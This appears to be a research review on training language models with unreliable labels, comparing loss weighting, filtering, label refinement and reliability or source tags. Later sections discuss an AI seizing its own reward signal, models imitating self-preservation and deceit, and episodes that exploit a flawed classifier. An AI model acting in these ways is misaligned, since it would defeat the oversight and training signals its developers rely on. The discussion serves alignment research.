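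An L2 penalty on the parameters restored part of the effect of weighting, because it stops the logits from growing. In the two-point example, adding (λ/2)(θ² + b²) to the total loss fixes the boundary at −0.30 when λ is 0.001 and at −0.51 when λ is 0.1. The effect of a weight of 256 therefore depends on λ, and a developer who wants a score of 0.5 to mean something definite has no obvious way to choose λ. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the logits and didn't restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect in a deeper network, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

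Vo (2025) found much the same in a replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*. With weights from 1:128 to 128:1, the share of dog predictions converged to one half after about 230 epochs. An L2 penalty again restored some of the weights' influence, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. Vo also trained networks to separate animals from vehicles after changing the mix of cats and dogs. All the networks stayed near 50% accuracy, including one trained without the change, so the test can't show whether weighting had an effect.

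Vo compared a linear model and a small neural network on points arranged in two interlocking crescents, and found that the weights permanently moved the boundary of the linear model, which can't separate the crescents. The weights had no lasting effect on the boundary of the neural network, which can separate them.

### Conflicting labels and short training

No network can fit every record if the same input appears with different labels. Suppose a question appears ten times, labeled "yes" seven times with a score of 0.9 and "no" three times with a score of 0.3. Unweighted training leads to a probability of 0.70 for "yes". Weighted training leads to (7 × 0.9)/(7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.875, and longer training doesn't remove the difference. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that, in linear models, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate.

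Whether weighting helps in practice depends on how often inputs repeat. Several annotators may label the same comparison, and many texts share an opening phrase but continue differently. If a long prompt occurs only once, no other record conflicts with its answer, so a large network can still memorise a wrong one.

Weights also matter if training stops before their effect fades. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The weights would therefore still affect the model at the end of most fine-tuning. But the size of that effect depends on when training stops, which developers choose for other reasons.

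Language-model pretraining often makes only one pass over most of its data. A weight of 0.05 makes a record's contribution to its single training step a twentieth as large, and the network won't see an error in that record again unless other documents repeat it. The fading result is therefore weak evidence about pretraining on fresh text.

Training for OLMo 3, an open language model, used quality-based upsampling, which repeats highly rated text more often. Extra copies act much like a larger loss weight. In theory, their influence also fades if the network fits all its training data, because a copy puts no new constraint on the decision boundary. A short pretraining run doesn't get that far. A quality rating isn't necessarily a reliability score, though, since a well-written page can be wrong.

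### Utility weights in training

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found a different problem. They studied weights that express how costly each mistake is. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to multiply the loss on pneumonia images by 99. The alternative is to train without weights, obtain a probability q for each diagnosis, and adjust it afterwards:

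adjusted probability = w · q / (sum of w · q over all diagnoses)

An unweighted pneumonia probability of 2% becomes (99 × 0.02)/(99 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 67%. A network trained with the weights would ideally output 67% directly, so the two methods should agree in theory.

In practice, adjusting afterwards did better, even when the researchers measured the result with the weighted loss. They trained a 121-layer network on chest X-rays from a collection of 91,324 single-label images, and fine-tuned an image transformer on the CIFAR datasets. Each figure below is the average of five runs, and lower is better.

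| Class with 99 times the weight | Weights in training | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The effect on decisions was smaller. The score for correct diagnoses, with pneumonia weighted 99 times, rose from 0.292 to 0.309, while the scores for cardiomegaly and infiltration didn't change.

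Autor and colleagues explain the result by how much learning lowers the network's loss. With a weight of 99, the best output is 99% for an image with an even chance of pneumonia and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance. Telling these images apart hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to teach the network the difference. The argument doesn't apply to images with a very low chance of pneumonia, because the weights increase how much the loss falls when the network learns to tell them apart.

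A simpler part of the explanation may be that weighting makes learning noisier. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190 of 64,000. Giving each a weight of 99 reduces the effective sample size to about 3,500. Autor and colleagues object that if lost precision were the full explanation, unweighted training should have done better even without the adjustment, and it didn't. But the adjustment is needed to match the weighted objective regardless, so noisier learning could still account for the remaining gap.

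The unadjusted predictions also show that the effect of the weights had not faded here, because they scored worse on the weighted loss than the predictions from weighted training. The X-ray network used batch normalisation, and on pneumonia both methods gave their best results within ten epochs.

Reliability weights use the same multiplication as utility weights, but they apply to training records rather than outcomes. A developer can apply a utility weight to any prediction after training, but can't do the same with a reliability score because a new X-ray has no recorded label to discount. The closest equivalent is correcting predictions after training, which a developer can do when every label has the same known error rate. In the earlier example of annotators with 70% accuracy, a prediction of 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8.

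When errors are more common in some records than in others, reliability scores add information that an adjustment after training can't supply. Statistical theory favours weighted estimates when some records are noisier than others, and unweighted ones when all are equally noisy. The NBER result is therefore evidence against extreme weights more than against reliability scores. A developer who makes assessed examples count 100 times as much as unassessed ones will lose precision in the same way.

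### Gains from weighting weak labels

Several studies of short fine-tuning runs report that weighting helped. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* compares weighting with filtering on four sets of questions. A weak model answers several versions of each question, with the options reordered or the text rewritten. Filtering keeps the half of the questions on which the model's answers vary least. Weighting keeps everything and uses a softmax function to convert each answer's share of the votes into a score. If four of five answers agree, the majority answer scores 0.95 and the other 0.05.

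The researchers fine-tuned with four pairs of weak and strong models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, for three epochs. The table gives the strong model's average accuracy across the four pairs. The first three columns of results use equal amounts of data, and the last two use all versions of each question.

| Questions | Ordinary training | Weighted | Filtered | Weighted, all versions | Filtered, all versions |
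|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.7% | 52.6% | 50.5% | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 67.0% | 74.1% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

With equal amounts of data, weighting beat ordinary training in 13 of 16 comparisons, and filtering beat it in 14. The biggest gains were on ETHICS, where ordinary training had left the strong models well below their weak teachers' average of 82%. Filtering raised them only to the teachers' level. On HellaSwag, weighting helped only when the strong model also saw the extra versions of each question.

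Those extra versions make the cause of the gains hard to identify. Even the equal-sized samples come from the reworded data, and reordering the options could by itself teach a model not to favour a particular position. A fair control would train on the same versions without scores, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Filtering also keeps the questions that the weak model answers consistently, which are probably the easier ones. *Trust Functions* found that this kind of selection can help even when the labels are replaced with correct ones.

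### Weights from trusted examples

A developer with a small set of trusted examples can weight each remaining example by how much training on it would help a model predict the trusted set. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) estimates that benefit without extra training. The method measures the model's loss on an example's recorded answer, with and without trusted examples in the prompt. The example's score is how much the loss drops when the trusted examples are added.

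The justification comes from Bayes' rule. If a record makes the trusted examples more probable, the trusted examples make the record more probable by the same factor. Placing the trusted examples in the prompt substitutes for training on them. Within each batch, the software then rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes a weight of 0 and the highest becomes a weight of 1. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The lowest-scoring record therefore gets a weight of 0 even when the batch contains no errors.

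The tests used four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged which of two models' answers was closer to a reference answer. In supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the weighted models won 71% to 83% of comparisons with unweighted ones. The trusted examples for Alpaca came from a corrected edition of the dataset. With DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, the weighted models won 61% to 65%. Scoring added about 1.5% to the training time. Each figure comes from a single training run.

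In other tests, the trusted examples came from one subject area, and the weighted models won 63% to 94% of comparisons. The scores in these tests reflected relevance to that subject. When the trusted examples were about sport, training examples about sport scored highest, though nothing suggests they were more accurate. Even on Alpaca, an example can score well because its style matches the trusted examples, as well as because its answer is correct. The unweighted models also did not use the trusted examples, so some of the advantage may come from that extra information rather than from weighting.

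Filtering at its best setting did nearly as well as weighting. Keeping the top quarter of examples won 48.7% of comparisons against weighting, while keeping the top half or top tenth won about 40%.

### Two speech studies

*QuaSR* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted a speech recogniser to four languages of Vanuatu, using field recordings of uneven quality. Its score multiplies reliability by ease of learning. The reliability part combines two or three signals: how intelligible the sound is, how many irregular marks the transcript contains, and how well the sound and text match. The ease part averages e^(−loss) over the 16 epochs of an earlier unweighted run.

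With the best combination of signals for each language, the share of wrong words fell from 32.3% to 28.3% for Nguna and from 69.7% to 66.2% for Lelepa. It fell by less than half a percentage point for Bislama and Nafsan. Choosing the best of four combinations for each language makes the method look more effective than it is. With all three signals, the share of wrong words fell by 1.7 points for Lelepa and 0.8 for Nguna, and hardly changed for the other two.

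Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of the recordings gave no improvement for Lelepa or Nguna, and discarding a fifth raised Nguna's error to 42.1%. There was only about one hour of Nguna speech, so even poor recordings were worth keeping. The ease factor reduces the weight of hard recordings even when their transcripts are correct. Li and colleagues write that the combined score beats ease of learning alone, but their tables don't include that comparison, so reliability's contribution remains uncertain.

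Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative control, in *From Reliable Text to Real Voices*. They trained a Burmese speech synthesiser first on artificial speech with known text, then on 48,043 real recordings with machine-made transcripts. They weighted each recording by how closely the transcripts from two speech recognisers agreed. The weight is (1 − d)³, where d is the share of characters on which the transcripts differ, and it is never lower than 0.1. A disagreement of 20% gives a weight of 0.51, and one of 50% gives 0.125.

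A version of one of these two recognisers, Omnilingual ASR, then transcribed the synthesiser's speech, and the researchers counted the wrong characters.

| Weights on the real recordings | Character error |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 23.27% |
| All 0.5 | 20.91% |
| All equal to the average scored weight | 21.09% |
| Scored weights, shuffled among recordings | 21.34% |
| Scored weights, shuffled among recordings of similar length | 21.13% |
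| Scored weights | 16.90% |

Shuffling keeps the same weights but assigns them to the wrong recordings. Of the 6.4-point gain, about 2.2 points came from lower weights overall and 4.2 from matching the weights to the recordings. The 2.2-point gain is odd because the training used AdamW, which should largely cancel a uniform change in weight. A cap on gradient size could produce this gain.

Measuring errors with a recogniser that also helped to set the weights could favour the scored version. Error rates were higher with an independent recogniser, but the three settings tested with it came out in the same order: 26.8% with all weights at 1, 25.1% with all weights at 0.5 and 19.3% with scored weights.

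The scores do reflect transcription errors. On 2,921 other recordings with official transcripts, the machine-made text had 5.9% wrong characters when the recognisers nearly agreed and 32.3% when they differed on at least 60% of characters. The recognisers probably also agree more on clear recordings, which are easier to learn from even when every transcript is right. The shuffling shows that the scores were higher for more useful recordings, but not how much of that usefulness came from correct text and how much from clear sound.

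The exponent also mattered. Weighting recordings by 1 − d instead of its cube gave an error of 23.25%, no better than giving every recording full weight. The cube cuts the weights of doubtful recordings much more sharply, and Lu and colleagues had chosen it from several exponents using a separate set of test sentences. Training made only one pass over the real recordings, so the weights' effect had little time to fade.

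### Repairing doubtful labels

Lowering a record's weight limits the harm from a wrong label but doesn't supply the right one. Lu and colleagues measured how much correct labels helped, using the recordings that had official transcripts. Training on the machine-made text gave a character error rate of 23.7%, and halving its weight reduced this to 21.2%. Training on the official text gave 15.5%. Scored weights might have closed more of the gap, but they didn't try them on these recordings.

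Doubtful data rarely comes with official transcripts, so in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) use a language model to propose corrections. They fine-tune the model on unreliable demonstrations, then have it write an alternative to each one. A judge, also unreliable, compares the two, and the alternative replaces the demonstration if the judge prefers it. They then train a new model on the revised dataset and repeat the process.

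Suppose 70% of the demonstrations and 75% of the model's alternatives are correct, with independent errors. Both are correct in 52.5% of cases, and exactly one is correct in 40%. If a judge picks the correct one in 80% of the cases where only one is correct, the share of correct demonstrations rises to 52.5% + 0.8 × 40% = 84.5%. No set of positive weights can increase the number of correct labels. The gain shrinks if the model has learned the demonstrators' mistakes, because its alternatives will then be wrong on the same questions.

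Ye and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, database queries and safe instruction-following, with small language models as the unreliable supervisors. Refinement improved on the first fine-tuned model in all four settings. DPO, given the same kind of judgements, brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. DPO needed a strong penalty to keep the model from exploiting the judge's errors, but the penalty also kept the model close to the mistakes it had already learned. Refinement also did better than DPO when people working under time pressure supplied both the demonstrations and the judgements.

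The experiments compare refinement with DPO, not with weighting, so they don't show whether it is better to refine a doubtful label or give it less weight. Refinement requires a model that can write a plausible alternative and a judge who can compare it with the original, while weighting requires only an estimate of whether the original is right. A developer could combine the two by trying to refine the lowest-scoring records and giving less weight to those that nobody can fix.

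## Writing the reliability into the text instead of the loss

A developer can also give every example's loss full weight and mark its reliability in the input. Each training text then starts with a tag, a word or token such as "trusted" or "doubtful", and the model learns to predict the text that follows. The model still learns the doubtful texts, but it associates them with the "doubtful" tag. When people use the model, the software puts "trusted" in front of the prompt.

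Weighting changes the loss on a text from −log p(text) to −c · log p(text), while tagging changes it to −log p(text | tag). Suppose 100 documents give the year a bridge opened. Twenty come from trusted sources, and all of them give the right year. Of the 80 doubtful ones, 24 give the right year and 56 repeat the same wrong year.

| Method | Probability of the right year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.44 |
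| Doubtful documents weighted by 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Doubtful documents removed | 1.00 |
| Tagged, prompt says "trusted" | 1.00 |
| Tagged, prompt says "doubtful" | 0.30 |

Here the model gives the same answer after the "trusted" tag as it would with filtering, but it has also learned vocabulary, grammar and many correct facts from the other 80 documents. Tags also avoid the fading that Byrd and Lipton found with loss weights. A network that fits every record can still answer differently after different tags, because the tag is part of its input.

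Now suppose only doubtful documents mention the bridge, and all give the same wrong year. With weighting, the network still learns that year, only more slowly, while filtering keeps it out of the training data. With tagging, the data don't determine which year the network gives after a "trusted" tag, because no trusted document mentions the bridge. The network has to generalise from other topics, and it may give the wrong year there too. How well tagging works depends largely on how the network handles such cases.

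### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared tags with filtering and weighting. They trained language models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In one task, they used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. They then had the trained model generate text starting from the "good" token. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

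The method closest to a reliability weight multiplied each sentence's log-likelihood by exp(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β is a constant. If β is 0.5, a clean sentence has a weight of 1 and one that is certain to be toxic has a weight of 0.14. Across three tasks (toxicity, personal information and Python style), this method and a close relative improved the text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. Filtering produced clean text but caused the largest loss of capability on two of the tasks. Tags did best overall, although filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat them on a test of whether the models could write working programs.

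Using the tags from the start also helped. On personal information, where lower is better, the model trained with tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that received feedback only in the second half.

These results are weaker evidence about truth than about toxicity. Both a classifier and the model in training can recognise an insult from its words, but a wrong date looks just like a right one. To tell true text from false, the model has to compare a statement with what it has learned elsewhere.

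### Tags that name the source

A tag can name a document's source without judging its reliability. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website in front of each document and left the model to learn what each site was like. They computed the loss only on the document, because training the model to predict the site name slightly hurt results. For the last 10% of training they removed the names, so that the model would also work without them.

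A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. One of the largest gains was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. Scores fell on three tests, and each figure comes from a single run.

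The names also worked as a control at use. The following results are for questions asked without worked examples.

| Site named in the prompt | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Invented site names also worked if they suggested the right kind of page. Gao and colleagues also replaced the names with meaningless codes, and concluded that the names help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A developer could therefore tag every document with its origin, which is usually known, and leave the choice of which origins to trust until someone uses the model.

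The untagged final phase is essential. When every training document had a site name and the prompt had none, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 28.8%, compared with 42.7% after ordinary training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) explains a related weakness, using artificial languages with known hidden structure. Models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring that structure from a short prompt, and at tasks with short prompts. With long prompts, they inferred the structure equally well and did better on the tasks. When every training document has a tag, a model has less need to learn to recognize the kind of text from a few words.

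### Labelling the internet "true", "false" and "unknown"

Oleg Trott proposed labelling some of the internet's text (about a trillion words, by Trott's estimate) "true", some "false", and the rest "unknown". During generation, the software would fix the label to "true". Trott expected more capable models to get better at connecting the labels with the text.

The labels were half of a plan to avoid rewards altogether. Trott feared that a powerful AI would take control of its own reward signal, and wanted to align it through a written prompt instead. That requires a model whose continuations can be trusted, which the labels were meant to provide. One commenter objected that most people know drugs could give them pleasure and still don't take them. Trott answered that people consider the downsides of drugs, while an AI driven only by reward would expect none from seizing its reward signal. Another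 objection was that developers already limit how far reinforcement learning can change a language model. Trott thought this didn't remove the problem, because seizing the reward is the optimal policy whenever it is possible, not a temporary instability.

The main objection to the labels was their cost. One critic wrote that AI companies train on poor data because they need the volume, and that nobody could produce a similar amount of perfectly labelled text. The "unknown" label makes the plan affordable, but it leaves the model with little information about what "true" means.

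Suppose labellers mark 0.1% of a trillion-word corpus as true and another 0.1% as false. Each label then covers a billion words, well under half of what Korbak and colleagues' small models were trained on. The remaining 99.8% is tagged "unknown", so when prompted with that tag, the model generates text much as an ordinary model would. With loss weights, the default score for unassessed text determines how much of the total weight the assessed text holds. Tags need no default score, but the model still has to learn from the labelled 0.2% how "true" text differs from the rest.

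When labelled text covers a question, the model can learn the answer. On other questions, it may rely on style. If 95% of the "true" texts are formal, 95% of the "false" ones are informal, and there are equally many of each, style alone predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. A model that had learned only this pattern would respond to the "true" label with formal prose, whether or not the content was accurate.

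The model may also learn to follow the majority. Suppose the most common answer in the unlabelled text is right nine times in ten on questions that both labelled and unlabelled text cover. The label "true" can then come to mean "give the most common answer, with about 90% confidence". This removes scattered errors but makes popular misconceptions worse, because if 70% of unlabelled texts repeat one, the "true" label raises its probability to 90%.

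In principle, the unlabelled text could contribute more. If labellers chose texts at random and a share π of all text is true, then

p(text | unknown) = π · p(text | true) + (1 − π) · p(text | false)

A system that imposed this equation could infer the other two distributions from the unlabelled text. Ordinary training doesn't impose the equation, and treats "unknown" as a third kind of text with no special relation to the others.

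Labelling only part of the data can work when the text itself reveals the property being labelled. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results on toxicity in its PaLM 2 language model by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

Another commenter thought that labelling all data with its source and epistemic status would help a lot but not solve the problem completely. The commenter suggested grouping web pages into clusters and having a language model describe each cluster from a sample of its pages, including an estimate of how factual it is. The new model would get this description as context during training but would not be trained to predict it.

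This would tag every document with little effort, but the describing model has to be a good judge of sources, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it would be. When shown a claim alone and told to review its statistics, all six models tested criticised every claim, even the valid ones. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the models chose the source with made-up, impossible statistics as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time, compared with only 7% to 36% when that source made its claim without the numbers.

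### Learned trust in sources

A model might learn by itself which tags to trust if other training data confirmed or contradicted the tagged statements. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained the model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-letter tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

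The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to check them against. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The new definitions were equally accurate under both tags, so the difference came from how the tags had been used earlier in training. The model had learned to take more from one source than from another, although the loss weighted both equally.

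The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it grew as the tags became better predictors of accuracy. When the tag agreed with accuracy 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the other evidence. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a possible partial explanation in the gradients. After the first stage, the gradient from a definition was more closely aligned with the gradients from questions about the same alias when the definition was tagged as reliable than when it was tagged as unreliable. A training step on a reliably tagged definition therefore also improved the answers.

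The effect didn't hold in every test. On questions that asked directly who an alias stood for, a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. The effect also disappeared when the person's name didn't come last in the definition. A separate test used the ordinary phrases "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model did better with "is" on direct questions about who the alias was, but not on questions about facts such as the person's country. It had connected the alias with the person even though the text denied the connection.

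### Negation Neglect

*Negation Neglect*, a paper from May 2026, found a much larger failure of the same kind. The researchers fine-tuned models on documents that presented false claims with warnings that they were false. Average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings it rose to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake is. If the averages are treated as probabilities, belief went from odds of 39 to 1 against the claim to almost 8 to 1 in favour. That shift would be right if the evidence were about 300 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, but a document that calls its own claim false should not raise belief at all.

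A simple model shows how ordinary training can produce this. Let the logit of the claim be b + w when a warning is present and b when it is absent. The claim starts at a probability of 2.5% with or without the warning, so b is −3.66 and w is 0. Every training document that contains the claim also contains the warning, so each step raises b and w equally. When the probability after a warning reaches 99.8%, the logit has risen by 10, with b and w each contributing 5. The probability without a warning is then 79%. The training loss is the same whether the model learns "this claim follows warnings" or "this claim is true", and under gradient descent it learns some of each.

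Text that gives the right answer without a warning would keep b low, so w would have to account for the difference. The good and bad tokens had this kind of contrast because both appeared throughout the data on similar subjects. A new false claim that appears only with a warning has no such contrast. The most dangerous text for Trott's proposal is therefore false text on subjects that the "true" text doesn't cover. Training on that text with a "false" label may teach the claim almost as well as training on it without the label, whereas filtering would remove the claim from the training data.

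An informal follow-up tested other warnings of similar length. Again, a flat statement that the document was false had little effect. Belief rose significantly less when the text was attributed to a known fiction writer, or when a credible expert called the claim false. The experimenter initially guessed that models handle these framings better because they resemble text seen in training.

But the experiment used only one false claim, and a critic pointed out that the model could have learned to disbelieve that claim without learning to heed warnings. The experimenter agreed that this was largely what had happened. Any mention of athletics or medals in the warning made a significant difference, while blanket denials remained hard to get working. A specific correction trains the model on a denial of one claim, so it works as extra data about that claim, and someone has to write a new correction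 for every false claim. A general-purpose tag was supposed to make that unnecessary.

How much a model appears to believe a claim in these experiments also depends on how researchers measure belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents that carried no warnings. At the highest reported dose, the models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, their choices based on the false answer were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than those of models trained on matching true documents. Overall accuracy in the game fell by more than those choices explain. A developer who tests tags should therefore check how the model uses a claim, as well as whether it repeats the claim.

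Another problem with numerical tags is that models misinterpret stated reliabilities even in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-way multiple-choice questions after reading a predictor's past accuracy and its choice on the current question. An accuracy of 25% is no better than chance, so the choice carries no information, while an accuracy of 0% means the chosen option can be ruled out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases, and they moved more at 1% than at 5%. A model might therefore need many checked examples to learn what a tag such as "reliability 0.05" means.

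### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train on false text without labelling it true or false. In the proposed design, Scientist AI, every training record has one of two forms. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a computation or something proven. A communication act states that somebody said something, and gives the author, place and date. Nearly all ordinary text takes the second form, including claims in scientific papers.

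One example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The training record states only that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, so the dataset can include false claims without asserting them.

The model, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and the whole dataset. A user who asks about a claim in the factual form should get that estimate, while a user who asks in the other form gets a prediction of what people would say.

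Few training records have the factual form, so the model might not learn to use it outside science and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second component, the Explainer, which proposes possible causes of each record. When someone has asserted x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible causes, and the Predictor must assign that explanation a probability. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that this makes the model estimate whether the statement was true as well as whether someone made it.

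Suppose x has a prior probability of 50%, and a source asserts x in 90% of cases where it is true and 30% of cases where it is false. One assertion raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. A second, independent source with the same rates raises it to 90%. If the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 75%. The model is meant to estimate the 90% and 30% from how each source's claims fit with everything else, whereas a loss weight requires the source's reliability in advance.

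#### The safety argument

The two forms are also meant to stop the model from adopting human goals. A model that imitates text may imitate the self-preservation and deceit in it. If it instead has to explain who wrote the text and why, it can treat those goals as facts about the writers. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects after release, because the dataset is fixed and developers are not allowed to choose between versions of the model based on what happened when people used them.

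The formal argument concerns harms that would require many wrong safety estimates that fit together. In the talk, Bengio compared this to the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Training does find winning strategies when it rewards winning, so the argument depends on there being no such reward. The resulting bound is

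probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C limits how much training can increase that share. If, for illustration, R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues prove the bound under a condition on C, but they argue only informally that C and R are small in practice.

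One objection is that a network trained only to predict could still develop a goal of its own. The reply is that such a network would have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, and coordinated distortions should be rare at every level of loss. One acknowledged gap is that the Explainer might miss beliefs the model can't express in words. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse, hostile prompts, or agents built around the Predictor.

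#### The assumption that tags threaten

The accuracy argument also assumes that the possible explanations include a correct one, that the data are informative, and that nobody selected the data to steer the result. Facts must also explain the data better than a list of who said what. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact, such as a property of a chemical, can account for many statements in different places. The words "x is true" must also keep their ordinary meaning inside the model. Bengio was asked in the talk which part might prove hardest, and he named the chance that this meaning would drift.

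*Negation Neglect* is evidence against relying on that last assumption. To a reader, "the society claimed x" works much like a warning not to take x for granted, and the warnings in the experiment had little effect on the fine-tuned models. However, the experiment used ordinary training, where the loss rewards only next-token prediction. Scientist AI's training would also penalise the model if its probability for "x is true" didn't fit the rest of the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues intend to train the model from scratch.

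The evidence therefore counts most against a less expensive version of the design, in which a developer rewrites documents as communication acts and fine-tunes an existing language model on them. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a possible experiment and suggest testing models on pairs of questions that differ only in form. A useful test would be to train a model on "the society claimed x" for a new false x, then ask it whether x is true. They specify what converting text into the two forms must achieve but give no finished algorithm, so the full design remains untested.

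### Labelled episodes instead of reinforcement learning

Roger Dearnaley has argued that tags could replace reinforcement learning for alignment. In reinforcement learning, a rater scores the model's behaviour, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour the rater scores too highly by mistake. In Dearnaley's alternative, a classifier labels a large set of recorded episodes "good enough" or "not good enough". The model learns to predict all the episodes with their labels, and when it is used, the software prompts it for "good enough" ones. Dearnaley claims that this model would work like one trained by reinforcement learning, but that developers could better predict its behaviour from the training set.

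If 1% of the episodes labelled "good enough" are exploits that fooled the classifier, a model that reproduces the labelled distribution will exploit the flaw about 1% of the time, while a reward maximiser could exploit it every time. Requiring only "good enough" protects the model in the same way as quantilising, which Everitt and colleagues studied and which means choosing at random among high-reward states.

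The main reply was that the necessary episodes may not exist. A critic gave the example of an AI that invents a new kind of business and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. Nobody has recordings of people doing that, and founders can't write down all their thoughts. The critic also asked how a program could become superhuman at a new variant of chess without reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that an old-style chess engine with edited rules would do it, and the critic then changed the example to Go.

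Dearnaley replied that reinforcement learning may make some abilities easier to reach, and limited the claim to alignment. That limit matters because asking for "good enough" episodes mostly reproduces the best behaviour already in the data. A developer could go further by sampling new episodes from the model, labelling them and training again. But over many rounds, episodes that the classifier mislabels as good would make up a growing share of the data, and the process would become more like the reinforcement learning it was meant to replace.

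Other critics doubted that the choice of method matters so much. A dataset selected to please people could teach a model to flatter them, whichever way it learns. A classifier may also fail on a plan unlike anything in its training data.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the paper that prompted the discussion, offers some evidence. It labelled harmful text during pretraining and, in one version, also used the model's predictions of those labels to steer generation away from harm. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

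| Model | Before safety fine-tuning | After it | After further training on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with steering | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Safety pretraining helped at every stage, and steering helped more. But as one critic of the paper pointed out, further training on harmless data brought back most of the original vulnerability in all three models. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also helped much more than safety pretraining, until the further training undid the fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so it can't settle Dearnaley's claim.

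*Negation Neglect* also raises the possibility that episodes labelled "not good enough" teach the behaviour they are meant to mark as bad. The risk should be lower when each bad episode has a good counterpart in a similar situation, as bad sentences did in Korbak and colleagues' data, and higher when a kind of misbehaviour appears only under the bad label.

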